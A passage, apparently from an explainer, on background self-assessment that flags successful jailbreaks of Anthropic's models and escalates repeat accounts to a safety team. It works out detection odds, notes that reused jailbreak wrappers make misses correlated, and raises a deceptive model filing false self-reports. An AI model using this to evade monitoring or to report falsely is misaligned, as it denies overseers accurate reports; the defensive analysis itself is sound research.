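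Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment in the background, where users don't see the verdict. Each night, ifeng reports, the system groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with repeated serious flags to a safety team, so a single miss matters less. If the assessment caught 45% of successful jailbreaks and misses were independent, an account with ten successful jailbreaks would avoid every flag only about 0.3% of the time. But misses are unlikely to be independent, because someone who reuses a wrapper that works will tend to get the same verdict each time. A deceptive model could also give a false report without any jailbreak. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that an NLA might still describe such a model's activations honestly, since the NLA's training rewards complete descriptions.
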